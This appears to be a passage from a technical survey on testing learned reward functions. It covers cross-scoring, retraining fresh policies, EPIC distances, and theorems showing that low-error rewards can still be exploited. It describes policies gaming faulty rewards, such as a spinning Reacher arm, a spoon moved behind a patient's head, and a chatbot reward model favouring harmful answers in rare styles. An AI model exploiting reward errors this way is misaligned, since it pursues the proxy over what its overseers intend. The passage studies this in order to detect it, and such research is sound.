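4. Train other policies on the true reward with the same algorithm and the same number of steps.
5. Report the true return of every seed at the end of training, as well as the best true return along the way.

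The policies trained on the true reward in step 4 show how much was achievable. Brown and colleagues made this comparison for simulated robots, averaging five PPO runs per reward. With the worst demonstrations, T-REX's policy for HalfCheetah travelled 46.90, while the policy trained on the true reward travelled 199.11. In Hopper, the figures were 15.13 and 15.94. Both T-REX policies outperformed the demonstrator, but only the one for Hopper came close to the policy trained on the true reward.

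### Why the best checkpoint is not enough

Suppose a training run produces these returns:

| Training steps (millions) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted return | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| True return | 12 | 25 | 31 | 14 | 2 |

After 30 million steps, the predicted return keeps rising while the true return falls, which is called *over-optimization*. A paper that reports only the best checkpoint would give the result as 31. But finding that checkpoint requires the true return, and someone training a household robot sees only the predicted return, which gives no reason to stop. A rule fixed in advance, such as stopping after 50 million steps, can be followed without knowing the true return. The best checkpoint is still worth reporting next to the final one, since the gap between them shows how much true return was lost to over-optimization.

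Choosing the best seed has a similar effect. If a reward leads to a bad policy in half of all runs, the best of three runs will look good seven times out of eight. T-REX's Atari scores come from the best of three runs, chosen by game score, so they don't show how often the other runs failed. This makes small successes such as Seaquest's less convincing, but the failure in Hero more so, because a best score of 0 means none of the three runs scored anything.

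### False alarms and false reassurances

Policy-based evaluation can be misleading. A policy may score poorly on the true reward because training failed, even if the learned reward is good. It may also score well despite a bad learned reward if the environment or the optimizer never exposed that reward's errors.

If a user ranks three places A, B, C and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent goes to A under either ranking, so a good true score doesn't show that the learned ranking is correct. Two of the six possible rankings put A first and would pass this test, but only one of them is correct. With ten places, 362,880 rankings would pass.

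False alarms arise because a low true return has several possible causes. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, list four: the reward doesn't fit the data, the agent fails to maximize the reward, people label the data incorrectly, or their aims differ from the game's score. T-REX, for example, scored 0 in Hero. PPO trained on the true reward produced the demonstrations, so it can learn the game from that reward. But the score of 0 doesn't show whether the learned reward favoured worthless behaviour or PPO failed to find the behaviour the reward favoured.

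### Cross-scoring

*Cross-scoring* can often separate these two explanations. It evaluates two policies under both the learned reward and the true reward. In the table below, L is the policy trained on the learned reward and T is the one trained on the true reward.

| Predicted return of L | Predicted return of T | True return of L | True return of T | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 5 | 40 | The learned reward is at fault |
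| 20 | 30 | 5 | 40 | The optimizer is at fault |
| 50 | 48 | 39 | 40 | No failure found |
| 50 | 45 | 46 | 40 | Training on the true reward fell short |

If a policy trained on the learned reward does badly on the true reward, but the learned reward still scores it above a good policy, better training would not have led to the good policy. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) use this comparison in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* to rule out training failures. In all three of their main tasks, the learned reward scored the failing policy higher. A more powerful optimizer might still find a policy that both rewards rate highly, but there is no particular reason to expect it.

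When the learned reward predicts a higher return for the good policy than for T, the optimizer has failed to find a policy that scores better on the reward it was maximizing. The learned reward may still be faulty, because a third policy might have a predicted return of 60 and a true return of 0. One way to check is to continue training T on the learned reward. If T's true return falls while its predicted return rises, the learned reward is faulty.

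The last row describes the result in the changed version of PointMaze, where policies trained on the preference reward had a higher true return than those trained on the true reward. T's usefulness as a standard therefore depends on how well the training that produced it worked.

A single training run can sometimes provide the same evidence without T. In the run that over-optimized, the true return is 31 at the 30-million-step checkpoint and 2 at the final one, yet the final checkpoint scores higher under the learned reward. A failure of the optimizer cannot explain this wrong ordering.

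### Why the policy has to start afresh

Many methods train a policy alongside the reward. AIRL's results in PointMaze show why using that policy to test the reward is a mistake. The table compares the true returns of the policies AIRL trained this way, called *generators*, with those of new policies trained on the finished rewards. Policies trained on the true reward averaged −5.19.

| Reward | Generator | New policies |
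|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 |

Both rewards would have passed if judged by their generators. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards are reasonable on the transitions the generators make but not on the different ones a new policy makes as it learns. The returns alone cannot rule out that PPO failed, but the large EPIC distances of both rewards also suggest that the rewards are at fault.

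Ibarz and colleagues had found something similar in Atari games. Their method trains the agent and the reward together, adding new comparisons between clips of play throughout. To test the learned reward, they took it from the most successful run in each of nine games, froze it, and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps. In no game did the new agent do significantly better than the original, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. In these three games, the predicted return rose as the game score collapsed, so the agents were successfully maximizing the learned reward, and the reward itself was at fault.

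Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with fixed rewards. When feedback continues during training, an annotator can mark an exploit as bad as soon as the agent starts using it. Testing with a fixed reward is therefore too harsh for a system that will keep receiving feedback, but it is right for T-REX, which collects no more data after the ranking.

The fullest study of retraining is *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023). They call the policy trained alongside the reward the *sampler*, because it generates the behaviour to be compared, and the new policy the *relearner*. In HalfCheetah, they varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained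 five relearners on each, so the results don't depend on a single learned reward.

Longer training produced better samplers but worse relearners, so ranking the settings by their samplers would have put them in the wrong order. In an example with 8 million training steps, most comparisons involved behaviour with a high true reward, while in one with 1 million they covered the whole range more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a reward trained mostly on good behaviour gives poor guidance to a policy that starts out random. This should be less of a problem for T-REX when its rankings include bad demonstrations, but those demonstrations give no information about behaviour above the demonstrated range.

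A second experiment rules out the optimizer as the cause of poor relearner results, because its environment is small enough to compute the relearner's policy directly. The environment has two rooms, and the true reward is for staying in the inner one. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The samplers had rarely visited the outer room, and the networks sometimes gave places there a higher reward than any in the inner room. Averaging five networks reduced these falsely high rewards, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers' own performance hardly changed, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the improvement.

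### A more accurate reward can be a worse teacher

The result of policy-based evaluation also depends on how the optimizer uses the reward. Recent evidence comes from language models, where the policy generates a response to a prompt and a learned reward model scores it. Developers usually judge reward models by *accuracy*, the share of response pairs they rank correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy can learn more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from an inaccurate one.

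Suppose a policy gives a good response and a mediocre one about equally often, and a terrible one almost never. Here are two possible rewards:

| Response | Reward P | Reward Q |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 0.99 | 0 |
| Terrible | 0 | 0.5 |

Reward P orders all three pairs correctly, but Q gets one wrong. The more a response's reward exceeds the policy's current average, the more strongly policy-gradient methods such as PPO increase its probability. The good response's reward exceeds the average by 0.005 under P and by 0.5 under Q, so the push towards it is about 100 times weaker under P. Rescaling the rewards to the same range doesn't help, because both already run from 0 to 1.

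*Reward variance* measures how much the reward differs among the responses that the policy is likely to give. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls to a thousandth of its value, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. They also prove that, for a simplified policy, even a reward that orders almost every pair of responses incorrectly can lead to fast improvement if it rates one good response far above all the others.

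They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They also compressed the differences in the true reward without changing how it ranked responses, which produced a perfectly accurate reward with low variance. The table shows the reward models trained on the two extreme mixtures, the true reward and its compressed version.

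| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from the dataset's responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards did. During the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one learned reward led to better policies than the true reward. But with longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. A short test can therefore make a faithful reward look unfaithful, or the reverse. Cross-scoring would help when a faithful reward looks unfaithful, since a reward that orders responses correctly should usually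 rate a better policy higher, even if training has not yet found that policy.

After one pass, variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.834 with improvement in the true reward, and accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.283. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.940. These figures come from a handful of rewards, one of them designed to have low variance, so the negative correlation isn't a general rule. Razin and colleagues consider accuracy desirable because it makes a reward harder to exploit.

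A different optimizer can reverse the comparison. *Best-of-n sampling* draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, without training the policy. Only the ranking of the responses matters, so reward P always selects the best of the n, while Q sometimes ranks a terrible response above a mediocre one. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models built from a different model than the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts, did well with best-of-n but fell behind with PPO.

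The results also depend on the starting policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models on four public reward models, the reward model that led to the highest true reward varied by language model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares reward models by training the same small language model on each, so that differences in the results come from the rewards. However, the ranking may not hold for another policy, and a small model may be too weak to find the errors that a larger one would exploit.

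### Harsher tests

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* shows that the result can depend heavily on the strength of the optimizer. It pairs nine hand-written substitute rewards with true ones and varies the size of the policy's network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Five of the nine substitutes led to a drop in true reward, and in four of those the drop came suddenly at a certain size. In a traffic simulator, for example, only the larger networks learned to block the on-ramp. Smaller networks let the automated cars merge, which slightly delayed other cars, so a test with a small network would have missed the problem with the reward.

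Three other kinds of optimizing power had similar effects, each in one environment. In the Atari game Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. When the automated cars could control their acceleration more finely, the substitute reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. In a simulated epidemic, more accurate information about infections slightly lowered the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern as in Riverraid for large models, where quality improves early in training but superficial features dominate later.

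A stronger optimizer doesn't always lower the true reward. Another substitute reward in Riverraid favoured surviving while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks generally flew better, lived longer and scored more points, although some agents exploited a bug that stops the plane at the start. A drop in true reward under a stronger optimizer is therefore evidence that the reward being optimized is unfaithful, because a faithful one shouldn't produce that drop. All nine rewards were written by hand, so the study doesn't show how often learned rewards fail this way.

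Changing the environment can expose errors in the learned reward that a stronger optimizer cannot. However well the agent optimizes, it will keep going to A while A is reachable, but blocking A exposes the wrong order of B and C. Evaluators can also change the layout, the starting position or how reliably the agent's actions work. The regression and preference rewards passed a test of this kind in PointMaze, where the wall was moved. Each change exposes only the errors that affect the best behaviour in the new environment, so evaluators need to choose changes that resemble what the policy might meet in use.

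### Finding the failure before deployment

Policy-based evaluation optimizes a policy against the learned reward and records any failure, rather than predicting it. The test can run before deployment, because a failure in a simulator takes computing time but harms nobody. To catch failures that real training would produce, the simulator has to allow the same exploits as the real environment, and the test has to use at least as much optimization as the real training will. Someone also has to be able to recognize that the resulting behaviour is bad, which is easy on a benchmark because the true reward is available.

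If cross-scoring shows that the reward caused a failure, the result is conclusive for that environment. A pass is weaker evidence, partly because training is random. If five independent runs all succeed, the probability of failure per run could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 successful runs. Even then, as Gleave and colleagues point out, the test is predictive only for transitions that occurred during testing.

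How much this matters depends on what the developer plans to deploy. If they plan to deploy the tested policy without further training, its true return in an accurate simulator is close to what they need to know, even if the reward is wrong elsewhere. McKinney and colleagues observe that the developer could then keep the policy and discard the reward. If the developer wants to reuse the reward with a new robot or a more powerful algorithm, a good policy from the old setup is not enough evidence that the reward will work, and they have to repeat the test in the new setup.

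## Why a reward can pass its tests and fail when optimized

The trajectories used to test a learned reward usually come from the same source as its training data. As the policy is trained to increase the predicted return, it moves towards behaviour that may be absent from those data, so a good test result is weak evidence that the reward is accurate there. This is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to fit a model and the cases it is used on. Such shifts often have causes outside the model, such as a hospital buying a new scanner, but in reward learning the reward's own errors help determine which behaviour the policy moves towards.

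### Optimization seeks out overestimates

Suppose a robot can choose among 1,000 equally good behaviours, and the learned reward estimates each return with an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average about zero across all the behaviours. But the robot chooses the behaviour with the highest predicted return, which is the one with the largest error, about 3.2 on average.

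When a robot chooses the behaviour with the highest learned reward, errors in that reward do no harm if all the behaviours are equally good. But suppose 990 familiar behaviours have a true return of 10 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while ten unfamiliar ones have a true return of 7 and errors with a standard deviation of 5. The robot will choose one of the ten worse behaviours about 95% of the time, because at least one of them usually has a large positive error. A test on 50 behaviours drawn at random would include none of the ten about 60% of the time, and the reward would then look almost perfect.

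Underestimates are less dangerous than overestimates. If the learned reward underrates a bad behaviour by 5, the robot chooses something else. The average error in a test weights both kinds of error equally, and it gives very little weight to an error on a rare behaviour, even if the policy will adopt that behaviour.

### Accurate rewards and failing robots

Tien and colleagues studied this problem in the robot-arm task Reacher and two other simulations. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a patient's arm. They took an expert policy trained on the true reward, made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time, and recorded 324 trajectories. They then used the true reward to label which trajectory was better in each of the 52,326 possible pairs.

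The data were collected much as in D-REX, but under more favourable conditions. The labels contained no errors, and the network received every feature that the true reward uses. The data also included the expert acting without noise, so no policy could do much better than the best demonstrations, and the learned reward could fail only by overrating worse behaviour.

They tested each reward on 1,770 pairs from 60 new trajectories and trained policies on it for a million steps. L is again the policy trained on the learned reward, and T is the policy trained on the true reward. Policy figures are averages over three training runs.

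| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.928 |
| Predicted return of L | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Predicted return of T | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| True return of L | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| True return of T | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
| Success rate of L | 0.100 | 0.603 | 0.013 |
| Success rate of T | 0.827 | 0.990 | 0.970 |

An accuracy of 0.976 corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.95 if there are no ties, so comparing returns on the test trajectories would have been very reassuring. Accuracy on the training pairs was about the same, so overfitting does not explain the failures. Poor policy training does not explain them either, because L had higher predicted returns.

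### What the policies did

The Reacher policy folds its arm and spins. The test data included folded arms that weren't spinning, and the learned reward correctly ranked those trajectories below successful reaches. But in the training data, states with fast-moving joints had slightly higher true rewards, so the network learned to give a little reward for joint speed, which isn't part of the true reward. Suppose it adds 0.1 per unit of speed. If speeds in the data never exceed 2, this adds at most 0.2 and seldom changes a ranking, but an arm spinning at a speed of 50 gets an extra 5 at every step.

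In Feeding, the robot moves the spoon towards the mouth and then past it, behind the patient's head. Let x be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line through the mouth, negative in front of it and positive behind. A correct reward for distance would be −|x|, but the network learned something closer to x. The two are identical in front of the mouth, and nearly all the trajectories approached from there. At 10 cm behind the mouth, −|x| is −10, while x is +10. More test trajectories from the same source would not have revealed the mistake, because they would also have approached from the front.

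The Itch Scratching policy turns the last section of the arm in a circle while staying near the itch. Its reward gave too much weight to the movement of two joints. The reward network did not learn that a proper scratch requires contact with the target, a minimum distance from the previous point of contact and limited force. Tien and colleagues tried more data, larger networks and removing irrelevant features, without success. Performance improved greatly only when they gave the network a ready-made feature recording whether the robot had just scratched.

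More data did not reliably help in the other tasks either. In Reacher, going from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 0.939 to 0.966 but lowered the true return from −13.3 to −42.7. In Feeding, more data raised the success rate from 0.057 to 0.603. Removing irrelevant features such as joint speed improved Reacher's policies almost in proportion to the number removed. It did not help in Feeding, where the network had misused the spoon's position, which the task requires.

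These results don't show how often learned rewards fail, because the researchers chose tasks in which failure occurs. In HalfCheetah, by contrast, the reward learned from the largest dataset preferred the policy trained on the true reward (a predicted return of 816 against 191), so the policy trained on the learned reward probably had a poor true return because its training was unsuccessful. Tien and colleagues attribute this result to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, a feature the network receives directly. That simplicity may also help explain T-REX's success in HalfCheetah.

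Chance also affects whether a learned reward captures the wrong goal. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, designed small grid worlds with deliberately misleading data. In some of them, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves. If the recorded agents walk to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success, and the learned reward may favor standing still anywhere. Across five random seeds, the methods differed mainly in how often the learned reward captured the wrong goal. In a grid with lava, standard preference learning had an average true return of 8.70 with a standard deviation of 12.83.

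Their own method chooses which trajectories people should rank next to reduce uncertainty about the reward. It reached 17.65 in the lava grid, with a standard deviation of 1.97, although they describe the statistical evidence across tasks as not particularly strong. The method selects from existing trajectories, so it can correct the mistake about still water only if one of them shows an agent stopping away from the goal.

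### When the EPIC ranking reverses

A reward distance might detect errors that accuracy misses. Tien and colleagues computed EPIC distances from the true reward using two coverage distributions, one from the reward-learning data and the other from the states and actions encountered in policy training. The table gives these distances.

| Comparison | Learned reward | On the reward-learning data | On states reached in policy training |
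|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, in Feeding | Noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| | Clean | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Size of the network | Larger | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| | Smaller | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Inputs, in Feeding | Food not visible | 0.684 | 0.699 |
| | Food visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |

The noisy labels came from a simulated person who usually prefers the better trajectory but makes mistakes when the returns are close. In the datasets checked, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong. Rewards learned from noisy labels had high test accuracy but led to much worse policies. The reward from noisy labels looked closer to the true reward than the one from clean labels when measured on the reward-learning data, but farther from it when measured on the states reached in policy training.

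This reversal alone is modest evidence. It comes from one task and three seeds, without confidence intervals, and the distances correspond to correlations between about 0.95 and 0.97.

The comparison of network sizes reverses in the same way, but the change is much larger. The larger network's reward had a correlation of 0.91 with the true reward on the reward-learning data and essentially none on the states reached in policy training. The extra capacity apparently helped the network to imitate the true reward on familiar data but not to generalize.

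Tien and colleagues also estimated how far policy training moved away from the data. They added the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences* in both directions. KL divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. In Feeding, the sum was 13.2 for the reward learned from noisy labels and 4.7 for the one learned from clean labels. Without the irrelevant features, the sums were 8.0 and 7.0, respectively. In Reacher, noisy labels led to a larger shift than clean labels with the medium dataset (8.9 against 6.8) but a slightly smaller one with the large dataset (6.7 against 7.4).

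The last two rows of the table show that distances on the reward-learning data can still be useful. When the network's input left out the food, its reward was already 0.684 from the true one on those data. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the input included the food. EPIC could detect this fault early because the recorded trajectories included spills.

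In the main failure on Feeding, an error in the learned reward leads the robot behind the patient's head, and the states there reveal the error. Before policy training, the dataset contains few or no such states. After training, researchers with access to the true reward can compute EPIC on the new states, which may help them locate the error, but they can already tell from the policy's true return that something is wrong.

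### Following the policy as it moves

One approach is to keep updating the reward during policy training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically refits a language model's reward, giving more weight to comparisons between responses that the current policy is likely to produce. This improved results in summarization and chatbot tasks. However, reweighting can only emphasize comparisons already in the data, so it adds no information about behaviour the starting policy never showed.

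Tien and colleagues tried collecting new comparisons. They repeatedly recorded ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled them with the true reward, and continued training both the learned reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, test error was still very low, but the policies were still poor. Ibarz and colleagues had found persistent exploitation only with fixed rewards, so continued feedback seems to help in some settings but not others. Tien and colleagues' experiment was preliminary and doesn't establish why the extra data failed to help.

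Sometimes the behaviour that exposes a reward's flaw already occurs before optimization. *CriticHack* (2026) examines rewards that judge a robot's progress from images. Such a reward can distinguish successes from failures, and the policy's success rate can rise during training. Over the same training, the robot can also handle the wrong object more and more often. Most of the initial policy's failures make little progress and score low. A robot that handles the wrong object appears to make progress, so its attempt scores higher than the attempts it is compared with, and training makes that behaviour more common.

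The starting policy already makes this mistake occasionally, so checking how the reward scores that policy's failures can predict the problem before training. *CriticHack* also describes a repair that needs no labels. The repair rescores each attempt on images in which the objects not named in the instruction are back in their original places, so moving the wrong object no longer looks like progress. Reacher's spinning and the spoon behind the head would be harder to catch by checking the starting policy's failures if that policy never did anything similar.

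### Mirage, a reward built to fool the tests

Gleave and colleagues deliberately made Mirage, their hand-written fifth reward for PointMaze, an extreme case. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it gives a higher reward than the true goal does. The spot is far from the starting position, on the other side of the wall. A random policy seldom gets there, and an expert has no reason to go.

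The table compares Mirage, whose policies did badly, with the regression reward, the most accurate of the learned ones. EPIC distances are multiplied by 1,000.

| Reward | Random coverage | Expert coverage | Mixture | True return of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

With random coverage, Mirage looked better than any learned reward. With expert coverage, its estimated distance from the true reward was the same as the true reward's estimated distance from itself, so the two were indistinguishable on this test. Mirage only looked bad with coverage from a mixture of the two policies, which switched between them every 20 steps on average. The expert's moves often took the point round the wall, and the random moves then let it stray from the route to the goal.

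The random policy's wide 95% confidence interval was a possible sign of a problem. It ran from 3.49 to 35.2, while the intervals for the learned rewards were within 1% of their means. Mirage's errors are confined to a small area, so the estimate probably depended on how many visits to that area each sample included.

The four deliberately poor coverage distributions did not expose Mirage either. Three of them put it within 0.06 of the true reward on the same scale. The fourth, which paired states at random, gave a distance of 42.4, with an interval from 9.22 to 85.9. Under all four, Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than any learned reward did.

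### Choosing the coverage distribution

The Mirage results support the advice of Gleave and colleagues to cover plausible transitions broadly, and they suggest some further precautions:

- Mix good and bad policies within the same trajectory. Separate recordings of an expert and a random policy would include few of the poor decisions that are possible only in places a competent policy reaches.
- Compute the distance under several coverage distributions. For each learned reward, EPIC changed by less than a factor of two between random, expert and mixture coverage, but for Mirage it changed by a factor of about 8,000. A difference of that size suggests that the errors are concentrated somewhere.
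- Report confidence intervals, since a wide one can mean that a few rare transitions dominate the result.
- Include trajectories from policies trained on the learned reward, if any exist.

Theory supports the last of these, since EPIC's regret bound is tightest when the coverage resembles the behavior of the policies optimized for the true and learned rewards. For training that penalizes departure from the starting policy, *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a bound that also depends on how well the data cover a series of distributions between those two optimized policies. Because the true reward is unknown, the method chooses data to cover the worst case among a set of candidate rewards. This protects against an unexpected exploit only if the set includes a reward that would expose it.

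The mixture caught Mirage because it happened to reach the right spot, whose location Gleave and colleagues knew. Suppose another spot lay at the end of 20 particular moves, each of which a random policy makes one time in five. It would complete the sequence about once in 100 trillion attempts. But if the learned reward also rose slightly with every correct move, an optimizer could learn the sequence step by step. Policy training could then find an error that a test based on random exploration would miss.

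*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes the same difficulty for learned simulators as a chicken-and-egg problem, because a good guarantee requires data from the policies that might exploit the simulator. Its solution is to train an agent that is rewarded where the simulator's predictions are wrong, and to collect data where that agent goes. Researchers could adapt this to a learned reward on a benchmark by training an agent to maximize the predicted reward minus the true reward, with both on the same scale. That agent would search directly for overestimates, but training it would require the true reward.

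### How small the error has to be

The results so far leave open whether a sufficiently accurate reward could be safe to optimize without testing the policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) answer this mathematically in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* for environments with finitely many states and actions. They measure the error of a learned reward R̂ by its average absolute difference from the true reward R under D, the distribution of state–action pairs in the data, divided by the difference between the highest and lowest true rewards. They measure regret as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies' true returns.

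For a chosen error limit ε and regret limit L, they call D *safe* if every learned reward with error at most ε leads to regret below L when a policy optimizes it perfectly. Otherwise, D is unsafe. When a reward has low error but its optimal policy has high regret, they call this an *error-regret mismatch*.

The first theorem is encouraging. If D gives every state–action pair some probability, there is an ε small enough to make D safe. Lukas Fluri, in a summary of the paper, gives a sufficient condition:

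$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{\text{range}(J)}{\text{range}(R)}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L$$

Here range(J) is the difference between the best and worst policies' true returns, and range(R) is the difference between the highest and lowest true rewards. The smallest value of D matters because a large error on a rare pair adds very little to the average, so the average must be even smaller to rule out such an error.

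Skalse and colleagues tested reward distances in random environments with 128 state–action pairs. If D is uniform, L is 0.1, and the returns differ as widely as the rewards allow, the condition requires an error below 0.00055. With a million equally likely pairs, the error must be below 0.00000007, and uneven coverage lowers the limit further. Fluri and colleagues show that the condition is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof could not relax it much.

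### Why any fixed error leaves room for failure

In practice, developers reach some level of test error and stop. Fluri and colleagues prove that for any fixed ε, a distribution is unsafe if there is a policy with regret of at least L whose state–action pairs have a combined probability below ε. They do this by constructing a reward that fails:

1. Take such a bad policy and list all the state–action pairs it can visit.
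2. Set the learned reward equal to the true reward everywhere else.
3. On the listed pairs, set the learned reward to the highest value that the true reward takes anywhere.

The error on a listed pair is at most the full range of the true reward, and the pairs have a combined probability below ε, so the average error is also below ε. But the bad policy receives the highest possible reward at every step, so it is optimal under the learned reward. If the pairs have a combined probability of 0.005, the learned reward can pass a test that requires an average error below 0.01 and still make the bad policy optimal.

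Fluri's example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. It could answer them in many styles, such as different languages or text with a cat emoji in place of every space. Some of these styles will be very rare in the training data, so the reward model can wrongly give high reward to answers in one of them while barely reducing its measured accuracy.

In some cases, no choice of data is safe. Suppose there are at least 1/ε bad policies, no two of which share a state–action pair. Their probabilities under D cannot add up to more than 1, so at least one has a probability of ε or less, however the developer distributes the data. For ε = 0.01, a hundred such policies are enough.

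This result requires many possible actions. If every episode starts in the same state, policies that share no state–action pair must all begin with different actions, so an Atari game with 18 actions allows at most 18 such policies. A language model can choose among an enormous number of responses, so the result applies much better to chatbots than to T-REX's games. The construction with a single bad policy does not have this restriction.

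Fluri and colleagues also prove that, without regularization, a set of linear inequalities determines exactly which distributions are safe. However, using the inequalities to choose a safe distribution requires knowing the true reward, the dynamics and which policies have high regret, and someone who knew all of these would have little need for a learned reward.

### Why staying close to the starting policy may not help

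Developers of language models usually subtract a penalty for departing from a *reference policy*, typically the model before reinforcement learning. This is a form of *regularization*, and its purpose is to keep the policy where the learned reward is reliable. With the usual KL penalty of weight λ, the best policy for a given prompt is

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\;e^{\hat r(a)/\lambda}$$

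where a is a response, r̂(a) its learned reward and π_ref(a) its probability under the reference policy. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that ordinary prediction error does not match this use of the reward, because the policy depends on the exponential of the reward.

Suppose a harmful response has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy and a true reward of −1. The learned reward gives it 2 and correctly gives every other response 0. The average error under that policy is only 0.000003. With λ = 0.1, optimization multiplies the harmful response's relative weight by e²⁰, or about 485 million, and its probability rises to 99.8%. This can happen because making a response rarer reduces its contribution to the average error in proportion to its probability, but increases the penalty for adopting it only logarithmically.

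Fluri and colleagues prove corresponding results for regularized training. If the reference policy is not already the best regularized policy for the true reward, and D gives every state–action pair some probability, a small enough error guarantees that the trained policy will have less regret than the reference policy. But if D gives a low enough probability to the pairs visited by some worst possible policy, there is again a learned reward with a small error whose optimal policy is bad. How low depends on the environment and the penalty, so a stronger penalty can make failure harder, but a fixed penalty does not rule it out.

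A separate theorem covers the standard procedure for language models, in which people compare responses from the reference policy. It applies if every prompt has at least one bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. Fluri expects language models to meet this condition in practice because they concentrate most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

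Tien and colleagues had already tried a related penalty in their robot tasks. They trained a classifier to distinguish the reward-learning data from the states reached in policy training, used it to estimate the divergence between the two, and subtracted that estimate from the learned reward. With weights from 0.01 to 10, the penalty made performance worse, apparently because the policy also exploited errors in the classifier. The classifier stayed fixed during policy training, so this result doesn't rule out better penalties.

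### From the worst case to ordinary training

Fluri and colleagues prove that a bad reward can satisfy the error limit, but they don't establish how likely training is to produce one. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and he leaves open how far this problem explains real failures such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards). He calls the results weak evidence that current techniques are not ready for high-stakes use. The theorems also assume perfect optimization, and a weaker optimizer might never find the policy that scores highest under the faulty reward.

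A better learning algorithm might avoid the worst rewards, but only up to a point. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that, for every algorithm learning from a fixed dataset with a limited class of reward functions, some permissible true reward leads to regret of order √(Cε). Here ε is the average squared error of the best available approximation, and C measures how poorly the data cover the relevant behaviour. If C is 100 and ε is 0.0001, the regret is 0.1, up to a constant factor. More data from the same source do not remove this term.

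That is another worst-case result, since the true reward in a real task may be an easier one. The robot experiments are evidence about more ordinary conditions. The rewards for Reacher and Feeding came from standard training on correctly labelled data, and nobody designed them to fail. In both cases the network learned a simple pattern that held throughout the data, and optimizing the reward led the policy to states where the pattern no longer held.

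## Forecasting failure from a small amount of optimization

One way to find out whether a learned reward fails under optimization is to train a policy on it fully and see whether the failure occurs. It takes less training to optimize the policy slightly, obtain true returns for the resulting trajectories, and extrapolate to stronger optimization. These trajectories can reveal more than held-out demonstrations because optimizing the learned reward makes the behaviour it overvalues more common.

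### Best-of-n sampling and short training runs

The simplest probe is best-of-n sampling, which draws n trajectories from a starting policy and keeps the one with the highest predicted return. A larger n means stronger optimization, and a single batch of trajectories is enough to estimate the result for every n up to the batch size. Suppose a batch has four trajectories whose true returns, in rising order of predicted return, are 1, 3, 4 and 2. Averaged over all ways of drawing n of the four, the true return of the selected trajectory is 2.5 for n = 1, 2.83 for n = 2, 2.5 for n = 3 and 2 for n = 4. The average true return peaks at n = 2, although the average predicted return keeps rising.

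The KL divergence between the distribution of selected trajectories and that of the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Each additional unit of divergence takes about 2.7 times as many samples, so best-of-n never gets far from the starting policy.

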